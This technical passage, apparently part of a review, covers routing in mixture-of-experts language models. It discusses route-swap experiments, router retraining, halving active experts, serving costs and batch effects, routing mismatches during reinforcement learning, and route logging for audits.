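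Adaptation explains why an early or arbitrary division of the tokens can work well, and why disturbing it after training may do great damage. Some stable rules still work better than others. In the Amazon testbed, the best model used a partly handmade rule that sent the half of the tokens most typical of one language to that language's four experts and let a trained router place the rest. Assigning every token by language, including digits and punctuation, gave a higher loss than using a trained router for all of them.

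## Experiments on trained models: sending an input to different experts

Replacing all of a trained model's routes with random ones, without changing its weights, makes its predictions far worse. For a minority of tokens, though, there is a better route than the one the router chose, among the experts it already scores highly. It is much less clear that any router could find that route without access to the text that follows.

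### Testing one route against 32 others

Yoon and colleagues ran the most direct test of individual choices. They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 48 layers that runs eight of 128 experts per token, and with its own solutions to 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model write several solutions to each problem and keep one that reaches the correct answer. This fixes the next token at every position, and each of those tokens lies on a successful path.
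2. Choose a token and a layer, and take the 32 experts with the highest router scores there.
3. Add random noise to the 32 scores and take the eight highest. Repeat this 32 times to get 32 alternative routes, each with the same amount of computation as the original.
4. Run each alternative in place of the router's choice, at that one token and layer only. Recompute the gate weights and let the rest of the model run as usual.
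5. Record the probability that the model then gives to the next token in the solution.

They sorted tokens by the average probability across the 32 alternatives. A token is confident if that average is above 90 percent, fragile if it is 50 percent or less, and ambiguous in between. In the last layer, the results were:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
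| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best of the 33 routes | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Router's choice is the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The choice among these routes hardly matters for nearly four fifths of the tokens. The gap averages about three points over all tokens, and almost all of it comes from the fragile ones. The gap on fragile tokens was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in the middle one. Yoon and colleagues note that no later router can correct a mistake made in the last layer. The last-layer gap was between 19 and 21 points on problems from two mathematics competitions and on graduate-level science questions.

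Three other models gave similar results on fragile tokens from the MATH problems:

| Model | Experts run per token | Share of tokens that are fragile | Router's choice is the best | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.9% | 0.8% | 20.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 12.8% | 1.8% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64, plus 2 shared | 11.9% | 0.6% | 24.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 14.8% | 6.4% | 20.8 |

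OLMoE is a partial exception. On fragile tokens, its router's choice of experts gave the next token a probability of 57.3 percent, while the alternatives by definition averaged 50 percent or less. The router therefore still did better than a typical alternative on these tokens, though it seldom chose the best one.

### How much of the gap a router could close

The 20.4-point gap that Yoon and colleagues report is the difference between one route, which the router chooses without access to the next token, and the best of 33, which the researchers pick after seeing that token. Some gap would appear even if no router could do better. If the probabilities from 32 routes followed a bell curve around 40 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would typically be about 21 points above the average. Yoon and colleagues don't give the actual spread, so the size of this effect is unknown,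 but it could account for most of the gap.

The best route does make that token more likely, but the token may have been only one of several good continuations. A solution might go on with "So", "Thus" or "Since", and different routes might favour different words. A search afterwards will find a route that favours whichever word the solution happens to contain. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the token was itself a lucky draw. They also changed one layer at a time, so they can't say whether errors in different layers add up or cancel out.

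The router's choice can be reasonable even though it was the best of the 33 routes only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with the 3 percent expected if all were equally likely to be best. In the same test, it ranked among the best ten 36.7 percent of the time, against 30.3 percent by chance. One explanation is that the alternatives are noisy variations on the router's choice, so their results vary more widely. Both the best and the worst routes then tend to be alternatives, with the router's choice somewhere in the middle.

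One bias favours the router over the alternative routes. The model wrote these solutions using the router's own routes, so they contain tokens that those routes had made fairly likely.

### Retraining one router

A fairer test is to train a router on these comparisons and see whether it chooses better on new problems, where it can't look ahead. Yoon and colleagues trained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 percent of the parameters. They used about 2,200 correct solutions for each of two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. At each token with a loss above 0.1 nats (a probability below about 90 percent), they sampled alternative routes to find one with a lower loss than the current route. If they found one, training raised the scores of the experts that only the better route used and lowered the scores of those that only the current route used. Training gave more weight to larger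 improvements in loss.

Yoon and colleagues then had each model write 160 answers to each of 90 competition problems and calculated how often at least one of K answers would be right. The retrained models did slightly better at most values of K, and for some values the 95 percent confidence bands didn't overlap. Those bands account for randomness in sampling answers but not for the choice of problems. Yoon and colleagues call the shifts small and offer them only as a check that an effect exists.

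On solutions written by the original Qwen3 model, the update widened the gap between the router's choice and the best route from 19.2 to 21.9 points. The average probability of the next token fell from 37.5 to 35.0 percent, although the new router chose the best route for fragile tokens more often, 1.9 percent of the time instead of 0.6. In solutions that the updated model wrote itself, 8.2 percent of tokens were fragile, down from 9.8. The better pass rates may come from this reduction in fragile tokens, since the router got no closer to the best route on those that remained.

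The gains might also come from extra training on correct solutions, though there is some evidence against this. *Routing by Analogy* (Lyu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) trained only the routers of three models on benchmark questions in the ordinary way, and accuracy across all its tests fell by 0.7 to 3.2 points. However, it trained the routers in every layer and used different data. The update therefore shows that a different router can get slightly better results from the same experts, but the improvement is only a small part of what the 20-point gap seems to make possible.

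### Which experts run and how much each one counts

A router both selects experts and sets their gate weights. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, separated these two jobs in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers of 256 experts and runs eight of them per token. They overrode the router in three ways and always ran eight experts:

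| Rule | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Change | Added loss, in nats | Change in perplexity on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router's experts and weights | 6.64 | | | |
| Router's experts, equal weights | 9.95 | +49.7% | 0.40 | +20.3% |
| Experts sampled by router probability | 27.22 | +310% | 1.41 | +135% |
| Experts chosen uniformly at random | 117.39 | +1,667% | 2.87 | +623% |

Selection matters more than weighting. Chen and Yao put the ratio at about six by comparing the 310 percent increase with the 49.7 percent increase, but the ratio is 3.5 when measured by added loss. In a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the increases were 34, 218 and 2,436 percent.

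Sampling does a lot of damage here, yet Yoon and colleagues found sampled routes that beat the router's own. The sampling rule is the same, because Yoon and colleagues added a kind of noise that makes taking the top eight mathematically equivalent to drawing experts according to the router's probabilities. But they drew from the 32 highest-scoring experts and changed one layer for one token, whereas Chen and Yao drew from all 256 experts throughout the model. Chen and Yao's router puts only 18 percent of its probability on the top eight experts together, so the first expert drawn falls outside the top eight 82 percent of the time. The two results are consistent if the router is good at separating a few dozen suitable experts from the rest but poor at ordering those few dozen on hard tokens.

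Much of this damage probably comes from sending experts tokens unlike those they trained on, since fresh random draws raised perplexity by only 19 to 30 percent in small models that trained with them from the start. An experiment in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) supports this explanation. OLMoE normally runs eight of its 64 experts, and running 16 left its perplexity at 10.75, level with the original. Running all 64 raised perplexity to 34.44, although every added expert had a lower weight than the original eight, and reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 53.1 to 34.7 percent. For this model, leaving experts out helps accuracy as well as saving computation.

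The router's weights could perhaps be improved even when it selects the right experts. Li (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, kept the eight experts that OLMoE's router selected but moved their total weight onto one of them. The expert with the highest router score was the best one to receive it only 17.2 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent by chance. However, giving all the weight to the best expert, again chosen with the answer known, lowered the loss by only 0.02 nats.

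Li then trained a small network to set the expert weights in OLMoE's last layer. It lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.15 nats, but when trained on Wikipedia text alone, it raised the loss on general web text by 0.017 nats. When trained on both kinds of text, it lowered the loss on web text by only 0.005 nats. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from adapting to one kind of writing, and there is little sign of a general error in how the router weights its experts.

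### Halving the number of active experts

The exact weights matter less than the selection of experts, but simply dropping the lowest-ranked experts from each route to save computation still lowers accuracy by several points. Chen and Yao traced most of this loss to the weights of the remaining experts.

Suppose eight experts each have a gate weight of 1/8. If the model runs only four and renormalises their weights, each weight doubles to 1/4. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains why this makes the layer's output too large. If the experts' outputs have similar lengths and point in mostly unrelated directions, the length of their weighted sum is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This square root is √(8/64), or 0.35, with eight experts and √(4/16), or 0.50, with four. The layer therefore adds a vector about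 41 percent longer than the rest of the model was trained with.

Chen and Yao's remedy is to run the top k₁ experts but normalise over the top k₂:

w_i = p_i / (sum of p_j over the top k₂ experts), for each expert i in the top k₁

Here p_i is the router's probability for expert i. The router has already computed all these probabilities, so a larger k₂ costs practically nothing. They tested this on two models without any retraining, using 2,000 MMLU questions and 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K:

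| Model | Experts run (k₁) | Normalised over (k₂) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8 | 8 | 81.65% | 95.0% |
| | 4 | 4 | 77.00% | 88.4% |
| | 4 | 16 | 81.30% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 | 10 | 89.45% | 96.6% |
| | 5 | 5 | 87.35% | 92.4% |
| | 5 | 10 | 88.90% | 95.8% |

With the better normalisation, the remaining losses are too small to distinguish from zero in these tests. Chen and Yao compared several values of k₂ on the same MMLU questions they used for their reported results, which makes the MMLU results look slightly better than they should, but the GSM8K scores support those results. Both models come from the same family. In the smaller one, the change halves the routed experts' arithmetic and cuts total arithmetic per token by about 17 percent, while memory use stays the same.

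The output's size can't be the whole explanation. In the smaller model, normalising over the original eight experts already prevents the weights from growing, yet MMLU accuracy was only 78.55 percent, well below the 81.30 percent from normalising over 16. When the model ran six experts, perplexity was lowest with k₂ = 8 but MMLU accuracy was highest with k₂ = 16, so choosing k₂ by perplexity on plain text would have reduced MMLU accuracy.

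The right rule also depends on how the model was trained. With six experts running, removing normalisation altogether lowered the smaller Qwen model's MMLU score by 27 points. OLMoE, by contrast, was trained without renormalisation, and *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* reports that adding it with four experts running multiplied perplexity by about 1,800.

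Given the halving result, about half the experts listed for a token in a routing log may contribute little that these tests can detect. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) uses this freedom in choosing experts to make a model's attempts at a problem more varied. It always keeps the top-ranked experts and samples the lower places at random.

### Adjusting routes for each question

In *C3PO*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) tried to improve routes while the model is in use. They first estimated how much accuracy could improve with better routes. For each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, they used gradient descent to adjust the routing weights until the correct answer became more likely. Replacing the default routes with these "oracle" routes raised the average score from 69.9 to 85.2 percent for OLMoE and from 66.4 to 80.8 percent for DeepSeekMoE.

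These gaps of about 15 points are weak evidence of bad routing, because a search that uses the correct answer and can adjust dozens of weights may be able to push a model towards that answer even if nothing else in the model supports it. A useful control would be to run the same search towards a wrong answer and see how often it succeeds.

C3PO chooses routing weights for a new question without using its answer. It finds the three most similar questions in a reference set that the model answered correctly, takes ten gradient steps to find routing weights that lower the loss on those three, and uses these weights for the new question. It worked best when it adjusted the routing of only the question's last token, in the last five layers and among the 20 highest-scoring experts in each. Average accuracy rose to 79.2 percent for OLMoE and 74.4 percent for DeepSeekMoE, which closed 61 and 56 percent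 of the gap between the unmodified models and the oracle. Li and colleagues say C3PO captures around 93 percent of the oracle, but they divide its accuracy by the oracle's, and by that measure the unmodified OLMoE already captures 82 percent.

Later tests by other groups found much smaller gains, and some losses. Lyu and colleagues tried C3PO on a later version of OLMoE and gained 1.3 points on MMLU, compared with 7.7 in the original paper. Accuracy was unchanged on medical exam questions and fell by three points on graduate-level science questions. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant that needs less computation and averages the neighbours' routing weights, with 100 reference examples per benchmark. On programming, mathematics and knowledge tests, average accuracy fell by 2.8 points in one model and 1.9 in another, and rose by 0.8 in OLMoE. These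 tests used different reference sets and mostly different tasks, so they don't refute the original result, but the large gains evidently depend on conditions that don't always hold.

Su and colleagues proposed a method that needs no reference questions. It adds an adjustable number, initially zero, to each expert's score in each layer. Before the model answers, five gradient steps tune these numbers so that the model better predicts the prompt. The model then writes 128 tokens, the method tunes the numbers again on everything written so far, and the cycle repeats. Layers where the router is more confident get larger adjustments.

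| Model | Average over five tests, default | With continuous re-routing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 50.9% | 53.6% |
| OLMoE | 33.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 41.8% | 43.7% |

Each model gained most on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the gains ranged from 3.7 to 6.7 points (6.7 points is 11 problems). On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the method took about four times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much time per problem (20.1 seconds instead of 10.7). Its results also depend heavily on which layers it adjusts. In the same model, adjusting randomly chosen layers gave an average of 49.8 percent and adjusting all layers equally gave 50.7 percent, both slightly below the unmodified model's average.

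Re-routing raised the accuracy of a majority vote over eight answers from 77 to 83 percent for GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. But the chance that at least one of the eight answers was right fell from 90 to 87 percent, so re-routing made the model's answers more consistent without letting it solve more problems.

The added numbers are the same for every token until the next round of tuning, much like the biases used to balance load across experts. So these gains show that a model can benefit from favouring certain experts for a whole task, but not that the router sent particular tokens to the wrong place.

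Lyu and colleagues came closer to correcting individual tokens. They stored hidden states from reference questions, each with router scores adjusted to make the correct next token more likely. When a new token's hidden state resembles a stored one, their method moves the router's scores towards the stored scores. Otherwise, it leaves them nearly unchanged. Accuracy across all their tests rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points in three models, and a version with compressed storage slowed the model by less than 4 percent. In OLMoE, accuracy on medical exam questions rose by 6.3 points for the third of questions that were least predictable for the model and fell by 1.1 points for the most predictable third. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that routes matter mostly where a model is uncertain. The overall gains also suggest that a practical method, without access to the answer, can so far recover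 less than one point of the apparent room for improvement.

Re-routing can also save computation by changing how a model reasons. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) suppressed experts associated with planning in four reasoning models. The models wrote a median of 30.4 percent fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by at most half a point. They still planned, but their next plan was more often to finish than to start another round of checking.

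## Measurements of running systems: inference cost and dependence on the batch

A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic, but a server running a chatbot usually spends little of its time on arithmetic. It has to keep every expert in memory, read the weights of the selected experts for each new token, and often send hidden states between processors. Servers process many users' tokens together, so the time a batch takes depends on which experts its tokens use. The batch can also change the routes, so an operator who reruns an old request may get different routes.

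### Reading the weights and using them

A server processes the whole prompt at once, then writes the answer one token at a time. While writing, it processes a batch of requests together, one token from each per step. If any of these tokens is routed to an expert, the processor has to copy that expert's weights from its main memory into the small, fast memory beside its arithmetic units.

Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, model the time for one mixture-of-experts layer as

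time = b · T + a · B · k

where T is the number of different experts the batch needs, b is the time to load one of them, B is the number of tokens, k is the number of experts per token, and a is the time an expert takes to process one token. They tested the model on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with at most 16 requests in a batch. A layer needed 48.8 of its 128 experts on average and took 176 microseconds. The average time rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the number of different experts.

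The reason, by a rough calculation, is that reading the experts' weights takes much longer than computing with them. Each expert in this model has 4.7 million weights, or 9.4 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The H100 processor in these tests can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 48.8 experts takes at least 137 microseconds. The arithmetic for 16 tokens would take about one microsecond at the processor's peak speed. Running fewer experts per token, as in the halving experiments, therefore speeds up this phase only if the batch as a whole needs fewer different experts.

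Larger batches help because an expert's weights, once loaded, can process several tokens. But when a router sends each of b tokens to k of N experts, each expert gets only about kb/N tokens, which Shazeer and colleagues called the shrinking batch problem in 2017. In training, they enlarged the experts' batches by pooling tokens from many processors and from all positions in the text. A chatbot can pool tokens from many users, but not from later positions in an answer, because it hasn't written them yet. Oncescu and colleagues estimate that Qwen3 needs about 1,600 tokens in a batch before arithmetic rather than memory limits its speed.

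### How many different experts a batch needs

Suppose every token picks k of N experts at random, with all experts equally likely and no connection between tokens. One token skips a given expert with probability 1 − k/N, and all B tokens skip it with probability (1 − k/N)^B. The expected number of different experts in use is therefore

N(1 − (1 − k/N)^B)

The table applies this to a model that runs 8 of 128 experts, like Qwen3 or Command A+, and to one that runs 16 of 896, like Kimi K3.

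| Tokens in the batch | Experts used, of 128 | Tokens per expert used | Experts used, of 896 | Tokens per expert used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.0 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 82 | 1.6 | 224 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 126 | 4.1 | 613 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 128 | 16.0 | 887 | 4.6 |

For a batch of 64 tokens, a dense layer would use the same weights for every token. The smaller mixture has to read nearly all its experts for a batch of that size, although each token uses only a sixteenth of them. Tokens in the sparser model share weights even less.

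Uneven routing lowers the number of experts a batch needs, because popular experts serve several tokens while unpopular ones often stay idle. The effect is modest unless the imbalance is severe. If half of the 128 experts got three times as much traffic as the other half, 16 tokens would need about 76 experts instead of 82. Similarity between the texts can matter more, since the router tends to send tokens from related requests to the same experts.

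The measured 48.8 is far below the formula's 82, but the batch often held fewer than 16 requests as some finished, so the comparison isn't a clean test. The formula gives 48.8 for a steady batch of between seven and eight requests. *XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match for DeepSeek-R1, which runs 8 of 256 experts for each token. The formula predicts 57 experts for eight tokens, and the measured count was 50.7 on school mathematics problems. The paper's figure for a batch of 16 on another test, 160.4, can't be for 16 tokens, because they could use at most 128 different experts. The count may include tokens from prompts.

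Speculative decoding, a common technique, makes the batch larger because a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. With eight requests and three predicted tokens each, DeepSeek-R1 would process 32 tokens, and the formula's estimate would rise from 57 experts to 163. The real increase is probably smaller, because Vankov and colleagues found that tokens predicted for the same request often share two to three times as many experts as unrelated tokens.

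### Choosing experts for the whole batch

Oncescu and colleagues reduce the number of experts the server must load by letting tokens share them. Each token keeps only its top few experts, then fills its remaining places with the highest-scoring experts already loaded for other tokens. These extra experts add almost no overhead because their weights are already loaded.

With three guaranteed experts per token, Qwen3-30B-A3B needed an average of 25.1 different experts instead of 48.8, and the latency of its mixture-of-experts layers fell by 39 percent. Accuracy fell from 60.2 to 58.6 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 62.1 to 61.2 percent on a programming test. Scores on two mathematics tests barely changed. Without the sharing step, three experts per token gave 45.7 percent on the science questions and 37.4 percent on the programming test. In the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, five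 guaranteed experts per token cut layer latency by 15 percent and lowered the programming score by 2.4 points. Users would see smaller speedups than these layer figures, because a model also spends time on attention.

Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, instead set a fixed number of experts for the batch and load those whose removal would change the layer's output most. They score expert u by

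D_u = Σ w² · ‖E_u(x)‖²

summed over the tokens routed to it, where w is the gate weight and ‖E_u(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output. The server can't know that length before running the expert, so a small linear formula predicts it from the hidden state. Each token then runs its eight highest-scoring experts among those loaded.

This method was compared with four earlier ones on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 16 requests per batch and one H100. SERE and opportunistic activation load every token's top one or two experts, Lynx drops experts chosen for few tokens, and ExFold sets a budget using each expert's average output length. Accuracy is the mean over eight tests.

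| Method | Accuracy, tight budget | Tokens per second | Accuracy, looser budget | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERE | 37.5% | 1,453 | 70.2% | 1,224 |
| Opportunistic activation | 43.0% | 1,373 | 70.2% | 1,191 |
| Lynx | 46.9% | 1,305 | 81.7% | 1,048 |
| ExFold | 44.4% | 1,395 | 79.8% | 1,226 |
| BASE | 76.4% | 1,464 | 82.5% | 1,350 |

The unmodified model scored 82.5 percent at 845 tokens per second. BASE therefore made it 60 percent faster with almost no loss in score, while loading only 16 experts per layer for all 16 requests. With a tighter budget of ten experts, the score fell by 6 points on average and by 19 on one programming test. The comparison puts opportunistic activation at a disadvantage, because the method guarantees each token only one or two experts here, while Oncescu and colleagues never went below three. None of the methods changed prompt processing, so the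 model received a good deal of its information before any restriction applied.

The choice of experts also affects test scores. With the number of loaded experts held fixed, Abbasi and colleagues got 42.9 percent on a set of seven tests when they chose experts by total gate weight, and 73.5 percent when they chose them by predicted contribution. An expert with a high gate weight may contribute little if its output is small, so reading gate weights as importance can be misleading.

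Replacing a missing expert with the loaded expert most similar to it also works poorly. This method scored 27.5 percent on four tests, compared with 74.2 percent for leaving the missing expert out and 76.5 percent for using the token's next choice among the loaded experts. The outputs of experts running for the same token point in almost unrelated directions. *HDA-MoE* (2026) calls lower-ranked experts "highly substitutable", but its result doesn't show that they do the same job. It found that swapping one for an expert just below the cut-off left the layer's combined output very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.949. However, replacing one of eight equally weighted, unrelated outputs with another unrelated one already gives a similarity of 0.875, and lower-ranked experts usually have less than an equal share of the weight. The swap changes little because each of these experts contributes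 little to the combined output.

Gains on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were smaller. Vankov and colleagues guaranteed each token its top-scoring expert, then chose the other experts by total router score. At a batch size of 16, this produced 7 to 13 percent more tokens per second, and accuracy stayed within one point on three tests. Their fastest setting increased speed by about 50 percent but lowered the score on a mathematics competition by 10.8 points.

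### Sending tokens between processors

A large model's experts don't fit on one processor, so operators spread them over several. The layer sends each hidden state to the processors that hold its assigned experts, then sends the results back. Shazeer and colleagues stated that this is efficient only if an expert's arithmetic per number sent or received exceeds the ratio of the processor's computing speed to its network speed, which could be thousands to one. An expert with one hidden layer of h units does h multiply-and-add operations per number sent or received, so they used experts with thousands of hidden units.

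The trend towards small experts tends to increase the data sent between processors. Splitting an expert in two and running both halves leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged but doubles the data sent, unless the halves are on the same processor. DeepSeek-V3 reduces this traffic by limiting each token to four machines, and Kimi K3 reduces it by compressing hidden states.

Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut-Connected Expert Parallelism for Accelerating Mixture of Experts*, measured communication time in an image model with one expert per processor. Communication took 60 percent of the mixture layer's time on eight processors with ordinary connections and 15 percent on eight with Nvidia's faster NVLink. Across several machines it approached 50 percent, even with NVLink inside each machine. They redesigned the layer so that its routed expert reads the hidden state from the preceding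 layer, which lets communication overlap with other computation. Inference became 40 percent faster on the ordinary connections and 15 percent faster on NVLink. Part of that gain comes from sending each token to one routed expert and one shared expert, whereas the comparison model used two routed experts.

The slowest processor also determines the speed of inference. Vankov and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-R1 handled eight requests, the busiest processor had to load 11.3 experts, compared with 6.3 if the experts were split evenly over eight processors. Limiting how many experts could be chosen on each processor reduced the busiest processor's load to 5.9 experts and lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 95.6 to 94.6 percent.

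### The best sparsity on a real cluster

The same overheads affect training, and they change which model is best to build. In August 2026, Sarkar and colleagues combined their scaling law, which favours the sparsest design for a given amount of arithmetic, with a model of how fast each design runs on Nvidia B200 processors. On 512 processors, the sparsest design they considered takes 1.70 times as long per useful operation as the densest, and the most finely split experts take 2.66 times as long as the coarsest.

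They then fixed the cluster and the number of days instead of the amount of arithmetic. For 32 processors over five days, an intermediate sparsity had a predicted loss 0.031 nats below that of the sparsest design. Across a range of larger budgets, the best designs left between 91.5 and 96.3 percent of their parameters unused for each token, and sparsity did not rise steadily with the budget. Accounting for hardware therefore weakens the case for sparse models somewhat, but the best designs are still very sparse.

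Sarkar and colleagues checked the ranking with four real training runs. A model with 126 billion parameters and finely split experts learned slightly more per operation for much of training than one with 250 billion parameters and coarser experts. The larger model learned more per unit of hardware time because it got about 1.2 times as much useful computation from the same processors. The curves were close together, and each design was run only once. The study covers only training, and a company that expects to serve billions of answers might choose differently because serving involves different batch sizes and memory requirements.

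### When other inputs change a route

Every batch-aware method makes a token's route depend on other users' requests. If another user's question causes the server to load expert 40, a token may use expert 40 instead of the expert it would otherwise have used. Capacity limits have a similar effect, because other tokens can use up an expert's remaining capacity. In expert-choice routing, tokens compete for experts directly.

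A server that uses none of these can still change a route by accident. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the answer. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Serving software uses different routines for different batch sizes, and these add numbers in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which expert is selected when two experts have nearly equal scores.

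*MoE Pretraining* (2026) found that near-ties become more common as the number of experts grows. Early in the training of small models with the same total and active size, they occurred in 2.7 percent of routing decisions with 8 experts, 6.6 percent with 16, 11.9 percent with 32 and 23.3 percent with 64. The paper also compared pairs of models whose training differed only in how the work was divided among processors. By the end of training, the two versions differed in 68 percent of routing decisions with 8 experts and in essentially all of them with 32 or 64, although quality was unaffected. A finding about "expert 17" may therefore not hold after retraining with the same recipe. Because these figures compare separately trained models, they don't measure how often one finished model routes the same input differently.

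*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of finished models in which the same prompt ran alongside different batches. A dense 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model always produced the same text, but a dense 14-billion-parameter version produced two different texts, so dense models can vary too. Qwen3-30B-A3B also produced two, and GPT-OSS-20B produced between three and four. Changes in routing are a plausible cause of the extra variation in GPT-OSS-20B, but this is unproven because the tests didn't record which experts ran.

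### Training and serving software disagree

The best measurements of flipped routes come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers. One program, built for speed, runs the model to generate answers. A second program recomputes the probability of each token and adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Both programs use the same weights but do the arithmetic differently.

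Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 mathematics problems, then passed the same text through the training program and compared the routes. They counted a route as different if even one of its eight experts differed. About 10 percent of the routes differed, and 94 percent of tokens had a different route in at least one of the 48 layers.

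The mismatch affects the predictions. Ma and colleagues measured a divergence between the two programs' token probabilities of 0.0015 for this model and 0.00064 for a smaller dense one. They then recorded the routes during text generation and made the training program use the same experts, though it still computed its own gate weights. The divergence fell to 0.00075, so almost nine tenths of the excess over the dense model disappeared. *Relax* (2026) reports a 38 percent fall in a related measure of mismatch.

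This remedy, rollout routing replay, can prevent training from collapsing. In one of Ma and colleagues' set-ups, ordinary training reached an average of 62.2 percent on four mathematics tests and collapsed after 60 steps. With replay, it reached 71.8 percent and stayed stable for all 180 steps. Replay slowed training by about 3 percent. In *Relax*, however, the reward followed the same course with and without replay. The benefit may be greatest in models that run one expert per token, where a flip replaces the whole routed output. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes replay as a major improvement that made previously unstable learning rates usable.

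Routes also change because training changes the weights. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that a single update changed about 10 percent of the experts selected for the same answer. This disrupted their training, which relied on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. They had first handled this by reusing the routes the training program chose before the update. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this method, which corrects only for updated weights, from rollout replay, which also corrects for differences between the training and inference programs.

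Zheng and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team later dropped replay because it used memory and might restrict the model. Their new sequence-level method computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If a flipped route makes one token twice as likely and another half as likely, the two changes cancel. Training was then stable without replay. Ma and colleagues averaged 69.0 percent by combining replay with the sequence-level method, against 66.8 percent with the sequence-level method alone.

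*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of replay. If the current router would choose expert 7 but the recorded route lists expert 3, expert 7 gets no training signal from that token. The paper's alternative keeps the current routes and discards the 8 percent of answers whose overall use of experts has shifted most. When writing and training ran at the same time, accuracy on two mathematics competitions peaked 4.5 points higher with this method than with replay. The measure of shift uses only each expert's total, so it does not change when two tokens exchange experts.

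### Reproducing a decision under audit

A regulator might ask which experts ran when a chatbot gave a particular piece of advice last March. Even if the operator still has the weights and the text, rerunning them may send tokens to different experts, because the original batch is no longer available and the software may have changed. The output may not show which experts ran either. Jin and colleagues point out that if two experts produce the same output for a token, the final probabilities are identical whichever one ran.

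The operator therefore has to log the routes as the model generates the answer. For Command A+, with 32 layers and eight routed experts per token, one byte per expert comes to 256 bytes per token, or about a quarter of a megabyte for a 1,000-token answer. The log should list the experts that ran after any capacity limit or batch-aware substitution, not just those the router first selected. It should also cover the prompt and all earlier tokens, because each new token's probability depends on stored values that the model computed under those earlier routes, as *PR2* (2026) notes.

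Even a complete log doesn't guarantee an exact rerun. Replaying the logged routes keeps the same experts but doesn't remove the rounding differences that also occur in dense models, and these can still change a word. Some researchers have built routines that give identical results whatever the batch or the number of processors. An operator who used them throughout and kept the same software could recover the routes without a log. Otherwise, an auditor who reruns a request and finds a tenth of the routes changed has no grounds for concluding that anyone altered the model, because Ma and colleagues measured about the same difference between two ordinary programs with the same weights.

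## Observing which inputs go to which experts

Researchers record which experts run on labelled text, then compare the counts for each label with those expected from random routing. They have found that routing in ordinary language models is far from random. The choice of experts correlates fairly strongly with particular words, languages and writing styles, but only weakly with broad subjects such as biology or philosophy. A few experts often run regardless of subject.

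### Counting and its limits

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) measure an expert's specialization in a domain as the share of the domain's tokens for which the expert is among the top k. A router that picked 6 of 64 experts at random would give each expert a share of about 9.4 percent. In DeepSeekMoE, only a few experts ran much more often than that on English text, French questions or school mathematics, and most showed little preference for any domain.

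Comparing an expert's share of tokens with chance can make the expert look specialized when it is only used often. An expert that runs for 30 percent of tokens in every domain is far above the 9.4 percent expected by chance, but it isn't specialized in any of them. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore subtract an expert's share of tokens in general text from its share in the text of interest. An expert that runs for 40 percent of tokens in mathematics problems and 5 percent in general text scores 0.35, while one that runs for 30 percent in both scores zero.

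A high score shows that the router routes the two kinds of text differently, but the reason may have little to do with the label. Suppose digits make up 20 percent of the tokens in mathematics problems and 2 percent in novels. An expert that runs only on digits, and on every digit, will run ten times as often on mathematics, even if it does nothing to help solve the problems.

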